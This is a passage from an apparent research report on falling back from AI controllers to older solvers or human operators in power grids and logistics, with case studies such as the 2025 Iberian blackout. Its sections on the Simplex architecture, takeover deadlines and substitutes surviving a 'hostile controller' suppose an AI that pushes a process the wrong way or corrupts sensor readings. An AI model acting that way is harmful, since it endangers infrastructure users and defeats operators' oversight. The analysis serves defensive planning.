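- |Σₙ Hₗₙ × Iₙₜ| ≤ Fₗ, so that no power line l carries more than its capacity Fₗ

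In the last constraint, Iₙₜ is generation minus demand at place n, and Hₗₙ is the share of each extra megawatt there that flows along line l. Real flows are only approximately proportional in this way, but treating them as proportional makes the problem much easier to solve. FERC (2012), a paper from the US federal energy regulator, uses this approximation to simulate both scheduling and dispatch.

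If the on-or-off choices are already fixed and costs follow straight lines, setting each generator's output is a linear program, which a solver can finish quickly and exactly. Choosing which generators to turn on is harder. Ireland's electricity market had 74 generators when its operator, SEMO, prepared *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2011). Over 60 trading periods, that makes 4,440 on-or-off choices and 2⁴⁴⁴⁰, or about 10¹³³⁶, possible patterns, too many for any computer to test one by one.

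Many operators used to get round this with Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the demand constraint with a price. Given a trial price λₜ for each period, the program schedules each generator separately to minimise

Σₜ [Cᵢ(Pᵢₜ) + Sᵢ × yᵢₜ − λₜ × Pᵢₜ]

The software then adds up the outputs, raising the price in periods when supply falls short and lowering it when there is too much. After several rounds the schedule is usually good, though it may need further steps to fix any constraints it breaks.

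American operators have since moved to mixed-integer programming. The solver first pretends that a generator can be partly on, which turns the problem back into a linear program. The cost of that answer is a lower bound, because no real schedule can be cheaper. The solver then adds constraints that rule out fractional answers, or splits the problem into cases and discards those that can't beat the best schedule found so far. It stops when

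gap = |cost of best schedule − lower bound| ÷ |lower bound|

is small enough, for example 0.1%. The same lower bound can be used to judge a schedule from any source, including an AI controller.

### Planning routes

Delivery routing has a similar form. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if a van drives directly from stop i to stop j, and dᵢⱼ the distance between them. The aim is to

minimise Σ dᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ

with every customer visited once and no van overloaded. Carriers often use heuristics, which are rules that find a good plan quickly without proving that it is the best one. A well-known example is the savings method, which Clarke and Wright published in 1964. It starts by giving each customer a separate trip from the depot (stop 0), then works out how much distance the carrier would save by joining two trips:

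saving = d₀ᵢ + d₀ⱼ − dᵢⱼ

If two customers are each 10 km from the depot and 4 km from each other, separate trips take 40 km and a joint trip takes 24 km, a saving of 16 km. The program joins the pairs with the largest savings first, as long as the parcels fit in the van. A second heuristic can then remove two links from a route and reconnect the pieces differently whenever that makes the route shorter.

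An ordinary computer can use a heuristic to plan routes for hundreds of vans. When delivery times are tight, the heuristic may fail to place some parcels, and a planner then has to hire another van or deliver late. A carrier that lost its AI router would mainly use more fuel and drivers' hours. It could estimate the increase in advance by running last month's orders through the older program and comparing the distances with those of the AI router's routes.

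### The cost of going back a generation

The move to mixed-integer programming is useful evidence because grid operators measured its gains over the older method. FERC (2011) gives the operators' own estimates of about $60 million a year at PJM and $52 million at the California ISO. A third operator, SPP, estimated $103 million, but that figure also covered a new day-ahead market and other changes. *Polynomial Time Algorithms and Extended Formulations for Unit Commitment Problems* (2016) reports that every American system operator adopted the method and that together they save more than $500 million a year. The organised markets serve roughly two thirds of the 4 billion megawatt-hours that Americans use annually, so the saving is about 20 cents per megawatt-hour, on wholesale prices that are usually tens of dollars.

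SEMO got similar results in Ireland when it ran the older and newer solvers on 154 daily cases from 2007 to 2009. The newer solver found a cheaper schedule in 83% of them, and in those cases it saved 0.591% on average, or about €35,000 a day. Going back to the older solver would therefore have raised generating costs slightly, but it might have lowered bills, because the newer solver increased what consumers paid in 57% of the cases. Market prices depend on which plant sets the price in each period, and neither solver was designed to minimise them.

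Older software can perform well on average and still produce a poor schedule in some cases. PJM put a new solver into service in August 2004, and Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott compared it with the old one in *A Mixed Integer Programming Solution for Market Clearing and Reliability Analysis*. On a day-ahead case with 885 generators, the two were almost equal. The paper gives the difference as 0.003%, but its printed totals imply 0.02% in the older method's favour. On a seven-day reliability study, however, the older method's best schedule cost $119.0 million, 19% more than the newer method's $99.9 million. Streiffert and his co-authors write that results are usually much closer and that a better version of the older method might have avoided the problem.

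Going back two generations would cost a utility much more. Before Lagrangian relaxation, many utilities used a priority list, which ranks generators by cost and starts them in that order until there are enough. Research from 1988 found that Lagrangian relaxation cut costs by 10% to 33% compared with such lists, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Tree Search Methods for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2022). By those figures, returning to a list would raise costs by 11% to 49%. A dispatcher could run a priority list with a spreadsheet, so this range is also a rough estimate of the added cost of having no solver.

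None of these comparisons involves AI, which hasn't taken over scheduling in most grids. A utility that switched off its AI today would more often lose forecasts or control over customers' equipment than scheduling. In the earlier example, a utility's forecast error rises from 600 MW to 1,500 MW. If it pays $10 an hour for each megawatt on standby and needs the extra 900 MW for four hours every evening, it spends another $36,000 a day. At $40 per megawatt-hour, meeting the 30,000 MW of demand in those hours costs $4.8 million, so the weaker forecast adds less than 1%. These prices are assumptions, but the extra would still be a small share of the total if standby cost several times as much.

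RAND researchers modelled larger effects for one bitterly cold week in Europe. AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings cut average costs by about 10%. AI that shifted demand to cheaper hours hardly changed prices, and AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. Losing the building controls would raise costs by about 11%, back to their original level. The actual increase might be smaller, because building owners could replace some of the AI with timers and simple rules.

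### When the loss is more than money

A fallback that costs 20% more can keep a grid running for as long as someone pays, but one that can't find a workable schedule at any price can't do the job. The newer method's average saving is little help in estimating how often the fallback would fail in this way.

Suppose demand is 1,000 MW and three plants are available:

| Plant | Maximum output | Cost per megawatt-hour |
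|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MW | $20 |
| B | 500 MW | $30 |
| C | 300 MW | $60 |

The cheapest plan is 600 MW from A and 400 MW from B, for $24,000 an hour. If the line from B can carry only 300 MW, that plan overloads it. A solver that accounts for this limit would cut B to 300 MW and run C at 100 MW, which raises the cost to $27,000 an hour. A cautious dispatcher without a solver might run C at its full 300 MW and B at only 100 MW, for $33,000 an hour. That costs $6,000 an hour more than the solver's plan, but it doesn't overload the line. A priority list that ignores the line would choose the $24,000 plan, which might cause a blackout.

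Power lines are also what Lagrangian relaxation handles worst. *Polynomial Time Algorithms and Extended Formulations for Unit Commitment Problems* points out that the method can't guarantee even a feasible schedule, particularly when the network's limits are included. In PJM's seven-day study, the older program's first three attempts broke those limits before it found a schedule that met them. An operator who went back to it might therefore pay less than 1% extra on most days but have no usable schedule on the most congested day, when staff would have to repair one by hand.

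Older solvers also do a poor job of scheduling plants with limited stored energy. SEMO found that the older solver left an average of 493 MW of available hydropower unscheduled, compared with 38 MW for the newer one. Batteries also have limited energy, and grids now have many more of them than Ireland had in 2009. If an older solver left them idle at the evening peak, the operator could run short even though enough power was physically available.

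In the modelled week in Europe, too, the AI affected reserves much more than cost. It cut costs by about 10% and more than doubled the grid's energy reserves. If it stopped during such a week, the reserves would fall by more than half. A grid with 3,000 MW to spare could absorb that loss, but one that had let its power stations close because the AI provided reserves might have to cut off customers.

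Limited computing power need not stop a fallback from working. Streiffert and colleagues ran a seven-day study with hourly steps for the first two days and longer steps after that. This cut the number of periods from 168 to 90 and the running time from 1,348 seconds to 307, while changing the cost by only 0.03%. A much coarser version took 120 seconds, but its cost estimate was off by 0.8%. An operator that had lost most of its computers could still plan the next day or two by the hour and the rest of the week in longer steps.

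### The Simplex architecture

An adequate older program also needs a way to take control. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, was designed for this handover. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that develops the idea, describes it as a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The system keeps the safety of the second while gaining the features of the first. It works in a repeating cycle:

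1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. A safety check predicts where that action would take the system.
3. If the simple controller could still recover the system from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If it couldn't, the switch gives control to the simple controller.

Sha illustrates the principle with a new sorting program that is fast but may contain bugs. A check tests whether its output is in order and contains the right items. If the output fails, BubbleSort, a slow method that people have proved correct, sorts the list again. The final result is correct whatever the new component does, and the worst outcome is a delay. Sha notes that the component could even be a human.

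The simple controller has to be reliable enough to do the critical work alone. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides about Sha's paper, Foo summarises the paper's finding that a simple, reliable core matters more than how diverse the components are. For a utility, this favours a plain rule-based controller over a second AI from another supplier.

Power scheduling is like the sorting example. Finding a good schedule requires a long search, but a short program can check whether a proposed one meets demand and stays within the limits of every line and generator. It can also compare the schedule's cost with the lower bound. In PJM's seven-day study, the bound was about $99.6 million, so a check would have shown that the older method's $119.0 million schedule was nearly 20% above it. If an AI proposed such a schedule, the operator could reject it and use the solver's.

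Minute-to-minute control is more difficult because the check must detect danger in time to act. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that, under existing standards for autonomous systems, designers should define the conditions a system can handle, detect when it has left them and trigger a safe fallback. Across four fields, including power systems, they found recurring gaps in monitoring during operation and in safety guarantees for unfamiliar or adversarial conditions.

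### How late a takeover can be

A simple example shows how much time a fallback might have. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it doesn't model any real grid or plant. Let x be how far a process has drifted from its target, and let u be the controller's action, which can be no stronger than U in either direction. The drift changes at the rate

x′ = a × x + b × u, with −U ≤ u ≤ U

Because a is positive, the process drifts faster the further it is from its target. The strongest correction is u = −U. It can reverse the drift only if b × U is larger than a × x, which means that x must be below

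L = b × U ÷ a

Once x reaches L, even a perfect controller is too late. Suppose L is 10, a is 0.1 per minute, and x is 2 when the old controller stops doing its job.

If the old controller goes silent, u is 0 and the drift grows as x = 2 × e^(0.1t). It reaches 10 after

ln(10 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 16.1 minutes

If the old controller instead pushes the wrong way at full strength, u is +U and the drift grows as x = 12 × e^(0.1t) − 10. It reaches 10 after

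ln(20 ÷ 12) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 5.1 minutes

A utility that has practised for crashes might have a fallback that takes ten minutes to start. The fallback would pass every test in which the AI switches off, but it would start five minutes too late to prevent damage by a hostile controller.

Recovery is also slow when the fallback takes over just inside the limit. If it takes over from the hostile controller after three minutes, x has reached 6.2, and the process is back on target about 10 minutes later. If it takes over after five minutes, x has reached 9.8 and recovery takes 38 minutes, during which any further disturbance could push the process past L.

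The safety check has to allow for its own delay. Suppose detection and switching take T minutes in total, and the AI might push the wrong way throughout. The check must then start the switch while x is still below

2 × L × e^(−aT) − L

The threshold is 6.4 with a delay of two minutes and falls to zero at 6.9 minutes, so a slower fallback couldn't guarantee recovery even if the process began exactly on target. A fallback that could apply only half of U would also have less time. It would have to take over within 9.2 minutes of silence or 2.2 minutes of hostile control.

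The times depend heavily on how fast the process drifts. If a were ten times smaller and L were still 10, the two limits would be 161 and 51 minutes. Some systems, such as a warehouse whose robots have stopped safely, don't drift on their own and so have no such deadline. A grid's frequency drifts quickly, so its fastest controllers would have to fall back automatically. The example assumes the sensors measure x correctly, which a hostile controller might prevent.

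### Software that no longer fits

Even a proven program fails if its model of the system is out of date. Streiffert and colleagues report that PJM's market grew from about 500 generating units to more than 1,100 within a few years. A copy of the scheduling software left unchanged over that period would have omitted more than half of them. It would still have run, and might have produced a plausible schedule, but for the grid as it was years earlier. Keeping a fallback current means updating its list of generators, network model and data feeds along with those of the system in daily use.

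A larger problem arises when the system changes to suit the new controller. PJM's history shows how this can happen, although both of its methods were conventional. Lagrangian relaxation assumes that a program can schedule each generator separately. That assumption fails for combined-cycle plants, in which a steam turbine runs on waste heat from gas turbines, and for dams on the same river, where water released from one dam flows to the next. Mixed-integer programming handles both much more easily. MISO later developed a detailed model of combined-cycle plants with an estimated benefit of $34 million a year, according to Chen (2020). Each such addition makes the older method a worse substitute, even if the old program still works.

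PJM also ran its old and new solvers in parallel for six months, and SEMO reports that it then dropped the old one because of the cost of maintaining both. This shows several steps in the erosion argument, in which a better method arrived, the operator built new features around it, and the old one was no longer worth paying for. Expectations rose too. Streiffert and his co-authors write that market participants would not accept a schedule even 1% from the optimum, though that is close to what the older method achieved in Ireland. A regulator could relax this standard in an emergency, since it protects fair payment more than it protects the grid.

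The same history gives a rough idea of how long rebuilding would take. PJM began talking to suppliers about the new solver in late 2002 and put it into service less than two years later. Engineers recreating an older method could work faster, because the mathematics is published and they could skip many features. But they might depend on the supplier even for conventional software. SEMO told market participants that it could not reveal the inner workings of its proprietary solvers and did not fully know them itself. SEMO's own staff couldn't repair the code, though people at the supplier could inspect it.

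Redesigning a plant around AI could go further because it can change the equipment as well as the software. Suppose the AI holds a process so steadily that engineers let it run closer to its limits, with a normal drift of 5 instead of 2 in the earlier example. The takeover times fall from 16.1 and 5.1 minutes to 6.9 and 2.9. The old controller hasn't changed, but a fallback that takes ten minutes to start would now be too late even if the AI merely went silent. If the plant had also removed a storage tank that used to slow the drift, the times would be even shorter, and restoring the old software would not replace the tank.

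### Grids where only some operators have AI

A changeover may also leave the AI controller and the older software running at the same time. If a grid is 300 MW short and each adds the full 300 MW without allowing for the other, the grid ends up with 300 MW too much. Engineers can avoid this by giving each controller a fixed share of the correction. This is easy when one company owns both controllers, but harder when neighbouring companies switch off their AI on different days.

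Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, simulated a grid with a mixture of operators. Some operators generate power, and others, called aggregators, buy it for groups of customers. Each tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them lose when generation and consumption don't match. In each round, the simulation picks one operator at random, which may then change its output or consumption. It chooses an action with the probability

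Pr(action) = exp(T × payoff) ÷ Σ exp(T × payoff of each possible action)

Here T sets how strongly the operator favours the best option. Poor choices are unlikely but never impossible.

The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, and in other tests to six generators or six aggregators alone. They tested separately whether AI helped by considering more options, deciding more often, losing communication less often, or choosing the best option more reliably. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 rounds per run.

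Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. Operators without AI could consider only actions close to what they were already doing, while those with AI could choose any action. When few operators had AI, the grid's overall score improved and stayed high. When more had it, the score improved faster, but more runs dropped into a much worse state. This change seems to begin at around three to six AI operators of each type, though the paper is inconsistent on this point.

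A long menu of options is risky in this model because unlikely mistakes add up. If 100 bad options are each 1% as likely as the best one, an operator will choose a bad option as often as the best one. A large mistake also leaves a gap that the next operator may be unable to fill. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could easily correct, so the working paper presents them as a stabilising influence. However, an article on RAND's website about the same study says that they struggled to respond.

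A score of zero is close to the best possible. Runs with few AI operators ended at about −15,000 on average, and the bad state was near −4.5 million. When the researchers limited even the AI operators to nearby actions but let them keep their other advantages, the score settled at about −970,000, which was steady but much worse than the best mixtures. A fallback that restricts every controller to small changes might similarly give up a lot of efficiency to avoid a collapse.

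The working paper is weak evidence about a real changeover. It has not been peer reviewed, its model can't represent an overloaded line or a spreading blackout, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study they built on. None of the simulated operators was hostile. The poor results also depend on AI operators occasionally choosing badly from a long list, which a better AI might do less often.

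The model's results suggest that the timing of a changeover matters. When the researchers gave every operator the full range of options, no run that reached the bad state recovered, because operators acted one at a time and couldn't coordinate a correction. Switching some of them back to older software at that point might therefore achieve little. On real grids, however, a dispatcher at PJM or ERCOT can order many generators to change output together. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority of this kind might be able to bring the system out of the bad state.

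## Whether human operators could do the job

People would have to do whatever older software can't, such as correcting a schedule that overloads a power line or phoning a carrier about a missing pallet. Whether they could depends on how fast the work must be done and how much of it there is. Dispatchers ran grids by telephone and slide rule before control rooms had computers, but those grids were smaller and changed more slowly, and automatic devices already handled the fastest events.

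### The first seconds after a failure

If a power station trips, the remaining generators slow down, and frequency at first falls at the rate

rate of change = f₀ × ΔP ÷ (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the lost power as a share of the running generators' capacity. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds the spinning machines could supply their full output from their rotational energy alone. The formula has a factor of 2 because rotational energy rises with the square of speed, so a machine that loses 2% of that energy slows by about 1%.

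If a 50-hertz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds loses 5% of its power, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second and drops a hertz in 4 seconds. If H is 2 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.625 hertz a second and drops a hertz in 1.6 seconds. H tends to fall as solar panels and batteries replace steam turbines, because solar panels and batteries connect through electronics and add no inertia unless someone programs them to imitate it.

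Both results assume that nothing responds. Frequency would then fall to 47.5 hertz in 10 seconds in the first case and 4 in the second. Below that level, generators in continental Europe may disconnect to avoid damage. If a dispatcher needed 30 seconds to read the alarm, choose a power station and phone it, the grid would collapse before the call ended. People therefore can't replace relays, governors or automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers when frequency falls too far.

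Where governors still work, people have much longer. Rearranging the droop rule gives the error that remains if nobody corrects a shortfall:

drop in frequency = f₀ × R × (shortfall ÷ capacity of responding generators)

If demand rises by 2% of capacity over ten minutes and every generator responds with the usual 5% droop, frequency settles 0.05 hertz below normal. If only half of the capacity responds, it settles 0.1 hertz below. Neither drop would black out a healthy grid, so dispatchers could do the work of automatic generation control (AGC) by phoning a handful of plants every few minutes. Frequency would vary more than usual, and dispatchers would need more reserve because each correction would arrive late.

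### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Voltage can get out of control as quickly as frequency. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Local voltage rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they absorb, so voltage tends to rise when operators reduce the flow of power. Operators can counter this by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

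On 28 April 2025, rising voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Investigators don't list AI among the causes, and the control rooms still had their screens and software. The blackout was therefore a test of how people handle a fast failure on a conventionally controlled grid. The times below come from *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, and *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

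| Time | What happened | Time left before collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power began to swing back and forth across the grid | 30 minutes |
| 12:19 | A second, slower swing began | 14 minutes |
| 12:22 | Voltage began to rise across Spain | 11 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Exports to France began to fall steadily and voltage rose faster | 84 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, cutting off 355 MW | 27 seconds |
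| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz tripped, cutting off 727 MW | 8 seconds |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces began tripping, cutting off 928 MW | 7 seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe | 5 seconds |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | 3 seconds |

The operators had half an hour between the first swing and the blackout, but they spent much of it calming the swings rather than preventing high voltage. They connected extra lines and reduced exports, following a protocol agreed with France, and the swings subsided. Because the swings had pulled voltage down, they also disconnected some shunt reactors. All of these steps tended to raise voltage later. The operators began reconnecting reactors at 12:22, but at 12:30 voltage was still within Spain's limits, and nothing on their screens would have looked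 like the start of a national blackout.

They had also asked for additional conventional power stations to help control voltage. The one Red Eléctrica chose needed an hour and a half to start and was due to reach its minimum stable output at 14:00. Two others would have taken longer. Coordinating with neighbouring operators was also slow, although accounts differ on how slow. According to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025), Portugal's operator agreed to reduced flows from 12:45 at the earliest, while Red Eléctrica says the adjustment with Portugal started at 12:27.

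The effects of the operators' actions were harder to judge than usual. EPRI found that voltage that morning was far too sensitive to changes in generation, to trade with neighbouring countries and to the operators' actions. Under those conditions, an operator who corrects one problem by hand can easily cause another.

By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that manual switching was too slow for operators to connect the rest in time. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. Conventional software could do this switching.

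Red Eléctrica (2025) instead emphasizes the generators, saying that the reactors worked correctly but can't make up for generators that fail to adjust their reactive power as voltage changes. The company has an interest in this explanation because it switches the reactors, while other companies own the generators. The panel's causes involve both the reactors and the generators. These causes are compatible because reactors absorb reactive power in fixed steps, while a well-tuned generator can adjust continuously.

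Speed alone wouldn't have saved the grid either. Many plants disconnected automatically, some of them at voltages they should have withstood, and each disconnection pushed voltage higher. Automatic load shedding then worked as designed, but cutting off customers raised the voltage further. Some of the automatic equipment was fast but followed rules written for a shortage of power, not for excess voltage.

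In the last seconds, Spain lost its lines to France when the frequency was 48.46 hertz. About 1.1 seconds later, Red Eléctrica recorded 47.79 hertz, a fall of roughly 0.6 hertz a second. That is close to the rate in the frequency example with H at 2, though Spain's imbalance was different. Red Eléctrica also says that Spain's inertia that day was above ENTSO-E's recommendation and that more would have slowed the fall only slightly. The panel's simulations also showed that higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

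People had more influence the day before the blackout. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes a generating unit in Andalusia that was due to run all day on the 28th until its owner declared it unavailable the previous evening. Another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning, Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security and decided no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Another plant in the south might have helped to hold voltage down, and human operators have enough time to make that kind of choice.

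Operators also rebuilt the grid, using supplies from France and Morocco and power stations that can start without outside electricity. Portugal's grid was fully restored by 00:22 the next day and Spain's transmission system by about 04:00. Several attempts to restart regions on their own failed. Power Magazine notes that telephone and radio links broke down at local grid companies and power stations, though the transmission operators' own systems kept working. A human fallback that coordinates by voice would need links that survive a blackout, and the panel recommends links that last at least 24 hours and are independent of the public networks.

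### How many people the work needs

Plenty of control tasks allow minutes or hours, but there may be too many of them for people to keep up. The number of people a control room needs at once is roughly

people = tasks per hour × hours per task ÷ share of time usable

The last term allows for breaks, handovers and waiting on the phone. With 400 tasks an hour, five minutes for each and 80% usable time, that is

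400 × (5 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 42 people

The same formula gives very different answers for different grid jobs. In the table below, the alarm rate comes from a slide in Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. The 40 hours of outage review in California and MISO's 10,000 possible failures are also real figures. The other inputs are assumptions, including 80% usable time throughout.

| Task | Work to do | People at once |
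|---|---|---|
| Phoning 50 large plants every half hour | 100 calls an hour, 2 minutes each | 4 |
| Reviewing a day's maintenance requests | 40 hours of work in an 8-hour shift | 6 |
| Reading alarms in a storm | 1,000 an hour, 30 seconds each | 10 |
| Phoning 500 generators every five minutes | 6,000 calls an hour, 2 minutes each | 250 |
| Testing 10,000 possible failures every five minutes | 120,000 an hour, 1 minute each | 2,500 |

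The first and fourth rows both cover dispatch. An operator that adjusted only its largest plants every half hour, rather than every generator every five minutes, would need 4 people instead of 250. The power would cost more, because small plants would run at fixed settings and large ones would follow demand less closely. Reducing the number of decisions will often help more than adding staff.

No realistic number of staff could test every possible failure by hand. If an operator lost its conventional solver as well as its AI, engineers could check the 20 or 30 failures that have caused trouble before and load the lines more lightly in case they had missed one. If the solver survived, a few people could run it and read the results.

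The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If two dispatchers each relieve an overloaded line without talking to each other, one may overload the line the other has just relieved. Every added person increases the coordination needed, so 84 people won't do twice the work of 42.

### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

Failures of conventional software offer a rough test of such estimates. NATS, which runs most British air traffic control, uses software to process the flight plans that airlines file. The Stack reported that on 28 August 2023, data for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped both the main system and its backup within 20 seconds. Staff had to process plans by hand.

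*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel set up by Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, counted seven terminals for entering flight plans manually, and staff had not been trained to enter full plans. According to Aviation News, the manual rate was 60 plans an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak.

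If all seven terminals were in use, each handled between eight and nine plans an hour, or one every seven minutes. At that pace NATS would have needed about 93 terminals and 93 people to process 800 plans an hour. Even if trained staff could enter a plan in three minutes, the formula gives

800 × (3 ÷ 60) ÷ 0.8 = 50 people

which is seven times as many as NATS had terminals for. Training alone would have raised the rate from 60 to at most 112 plans an hour. NATS would also have had to buy equipment that it would hardly ever use.

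Nobody was in danger, because the controllers still had working radar and radio and could limit the number of aircraft flying. Flight data filed earlier covered the first four hours. But The Independent reports that the failure led to 1,600 cancelled flights and affected more than 700,000 passengers. Air traffic controllers could keep people safe by handling only 7.5% of the usual number of flight plans. Grid operators could not do the same, because supplying 7.5% of electricity demand would mean a blackout for nearly everyone.

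The repair also depended on people. The engineer on duty was at home because of a public holiday. He needed 90 minutes to reach the site for a full restart, which he could not do remotely, and then the system could not readily verify his password. The failure lasted about seven hours. A company may have enough staff to run the fallback but still lack the person who can fix the failed system.

### Southwest's crews in December 2022

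The American airline Southwest developed a backlog that made itself worse after a winter storm hit the United States just before Christmas 2022. Southwest testified to the Senate that the disruption began as a weather event on 21 December and had become a crew-scheduling event by the 24th. According to documents from the Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Southwest used one program, nicknamed the Baker, to reassign aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, to reassign crews. The Baker did not properly account for what the crews needed.

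KHOU reports that Southwest's crew-scheduling system became overloaded. According to KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress*, the older technology and manual process could not keep up with the rate of changes. A message to pilots said scheduling was so far behind that staff weren't allowed to walk over and talk to the schedulers. Southwest cancelled more than 16,700 flights, and the failure cost it $800 million.

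The staffing formula misses what happened because it takes the number of tasks as given. At an airline, a crew that nobody reassigns will miss its next flight, which creates another task. Let B be the backlog, a the new tasks that arrive each hour, c the number that staff can clear, and r the extra tasks that each unfinished one creates per hour. The backlog then grows at the rate

B′ = a − c + r × B

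Suppose 400 tasks arrive each hour and the company has 30 schedulers instead of 42. They can clear 288 an hour. If r is zero, the backlog after eight hours is about 900 tasks, and the same staff can clear it in a little over three hours once the storm has passed.

If r is 0.2, the backlog B reaches about 2,200 tasks after eight hours. After about 6.4 hours, it passes c ÷ r, or 1,440 tasks. Above that limit, the backlog creates new work faster than 30 people can finish it, even if the storm ends and no other tasks arrive. There is a similar limit on how late a fallback controller can take over.

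These numbers are invented, and Southwest's real values of r and c aren't public, but its recovery fits the pattern. After several days of trying to catch up, Southwest cut its schedule to roughly a third of normal so that crews and aircraft could get back into position. Its aircraft, airports and most of its crews were able to operate throughout. A freight company that had to reassign drivers by hand could likewise refuse new orders, and it would lose less if it did so before the backlog passed the limit.

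### Ukraine in December 2015

People have also taken over successfully, including after an attack. On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of operators' computers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carry commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, and the companies kept running parts of their networks manually for some time.

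Most of the physical equipment still worked. The lines and transformers were undamaged, and the breakers had manual controls that crews could reach by road. The national transmission grid kept supplying power at the right frequency, so no one at the three distributors had to balance generation against demand. Crews had to visit about 30 substations and return the breakers to known positions. Ten crews, each taking an hour per substation including the drive, would finish in about three hours.

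After an attack on a national dispatch centre, people would have to keep deciding how much each generator should produce, which is harder than switching equipment back once. The Ukrainian companies also had staff who were used to working in substations. A utility that has automated its substations and cut its field crews could take days to reach all its breakers, even if it had the same manual ones.

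### Control rooms without their software

North American control rooms often lose part of their software. NERC analysed 521 energy management system (EMS) events, nearly eight a month, that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. NERC's reporting category for these events covers losses of monitoring or control that significantly affect a control centre's decisions for at least 30 minutes.

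None of the 521 energy management system (EMS) incidents is known to have caused a large blackout. Relays, governors and power-station controls don't depend on the EMS, so the grid mostly keeps running while dispatchers work without some of their usual information. They can hold generation schedules steady, phone power stations for readings, send staff to important substations and ask a neighbouring operator to watch the lines it can still see. They can also switch to backup arrangements, which North American rules require to be working within two hours.

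This is the best evidence that dispatchers can work without their main software, but many of these events were only partial outages. For example, a program that estimates the state of the grid might stop while measurements still arrive and commands still go out. Dispatchers also knew that the software would probably be back the same day, so they could postpone maintenance, schedule changes and other work that could wait. In an outage lasting a week, they would have to do that work too.

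Operators also have to know that the software has failed. In August 2003 the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working. For more than an hour the dispatchers didn't realise this and took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well, while power lines went out of service one after another. People phoned to tell them about problems, but the dispatchers trusted their screens. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

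### Operators, training and shifts

The United States has roughly 10,000 power distributors and dispatchers, and several thousand people in North America hold NERC's operator certificate. These groups overlap, and not everyone in them is on duty at the same time. A week has 168 hours. If an operator works 40 hours a week and spends a fifth of that on leave, sickness and training, a position that someone must fill day and night needs

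168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people

The 10,000 would therefore fill about 1,900 positions across the country at any moment.

Suppose a control room normally has 10 positions and a staff of 53. If it loses its AI controller and most of its software, and the manual work needs 42 people at once, it has to fill 32 more positions. With eight-hour shifts that is

32 × 21 = 672 extra shifts a week

on top of the usual 210. To fill them indefinitely at normal hours, the company would need about 221 operators.

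Overtime would reduce the shortage. If all 53 operators work five 12-hour shifts a week and cancel leave and training, each position needs only 2.8 people, so they can fill 19 positions. The company would still have to borrow about 65 people. Tired staff also work more slowly and make more mistakes. If the usable share of their time fell from 80% to 70%, the same work would need 48 people at once instead of 42.

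Some of the 65 could be retired dispatchers, trainers or planning engineers who once worked in the control room. Operators from another utility would understand the principles and could answer phones or log readings straight away. But their own utility might not be able to spare them, and they wouldn't know which local line overloads first on a hot afternoon.

Training new operators is slow. American labour statisticians class the occupation as needing more than a year of on-the-job training, and new dispatchers learn largely by sitting beside experienced ones. If every operator, including those just trained, could train one newcomer a year, a staff of 53 would grow to 106 after one year and 212 after two. Reaching 221 would take slightly more than two years, even with no resignations and enough applicants. Instructors who had only ever supervised an AI would also find it hard to teach manual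 dispatch.

Freight companies could find people more easily than utilities could. Roughly 200,000 Americans work as dispatchers of trucks, taxis, repair crews and similar services, and a new employee could probably learn to phone carriers about missed pickups within weeks. C.H. Robinson would need about 44 people for that work and could hire them far sooner than a utility could train as many grid operators.

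## Whether the substitutes would survive a hostile controller

Solvers, dispatchers and field crews have all taken over from failed software, but in most of those cases nobody was trying to stop them. Whether a substitute would survive a hostile controller depends largely on what it shares with that controller.

Safety engineers allow for common weaknesses with a number called β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. If the component and its backup each fail with probability p, both fail together with a probability of roughly

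β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

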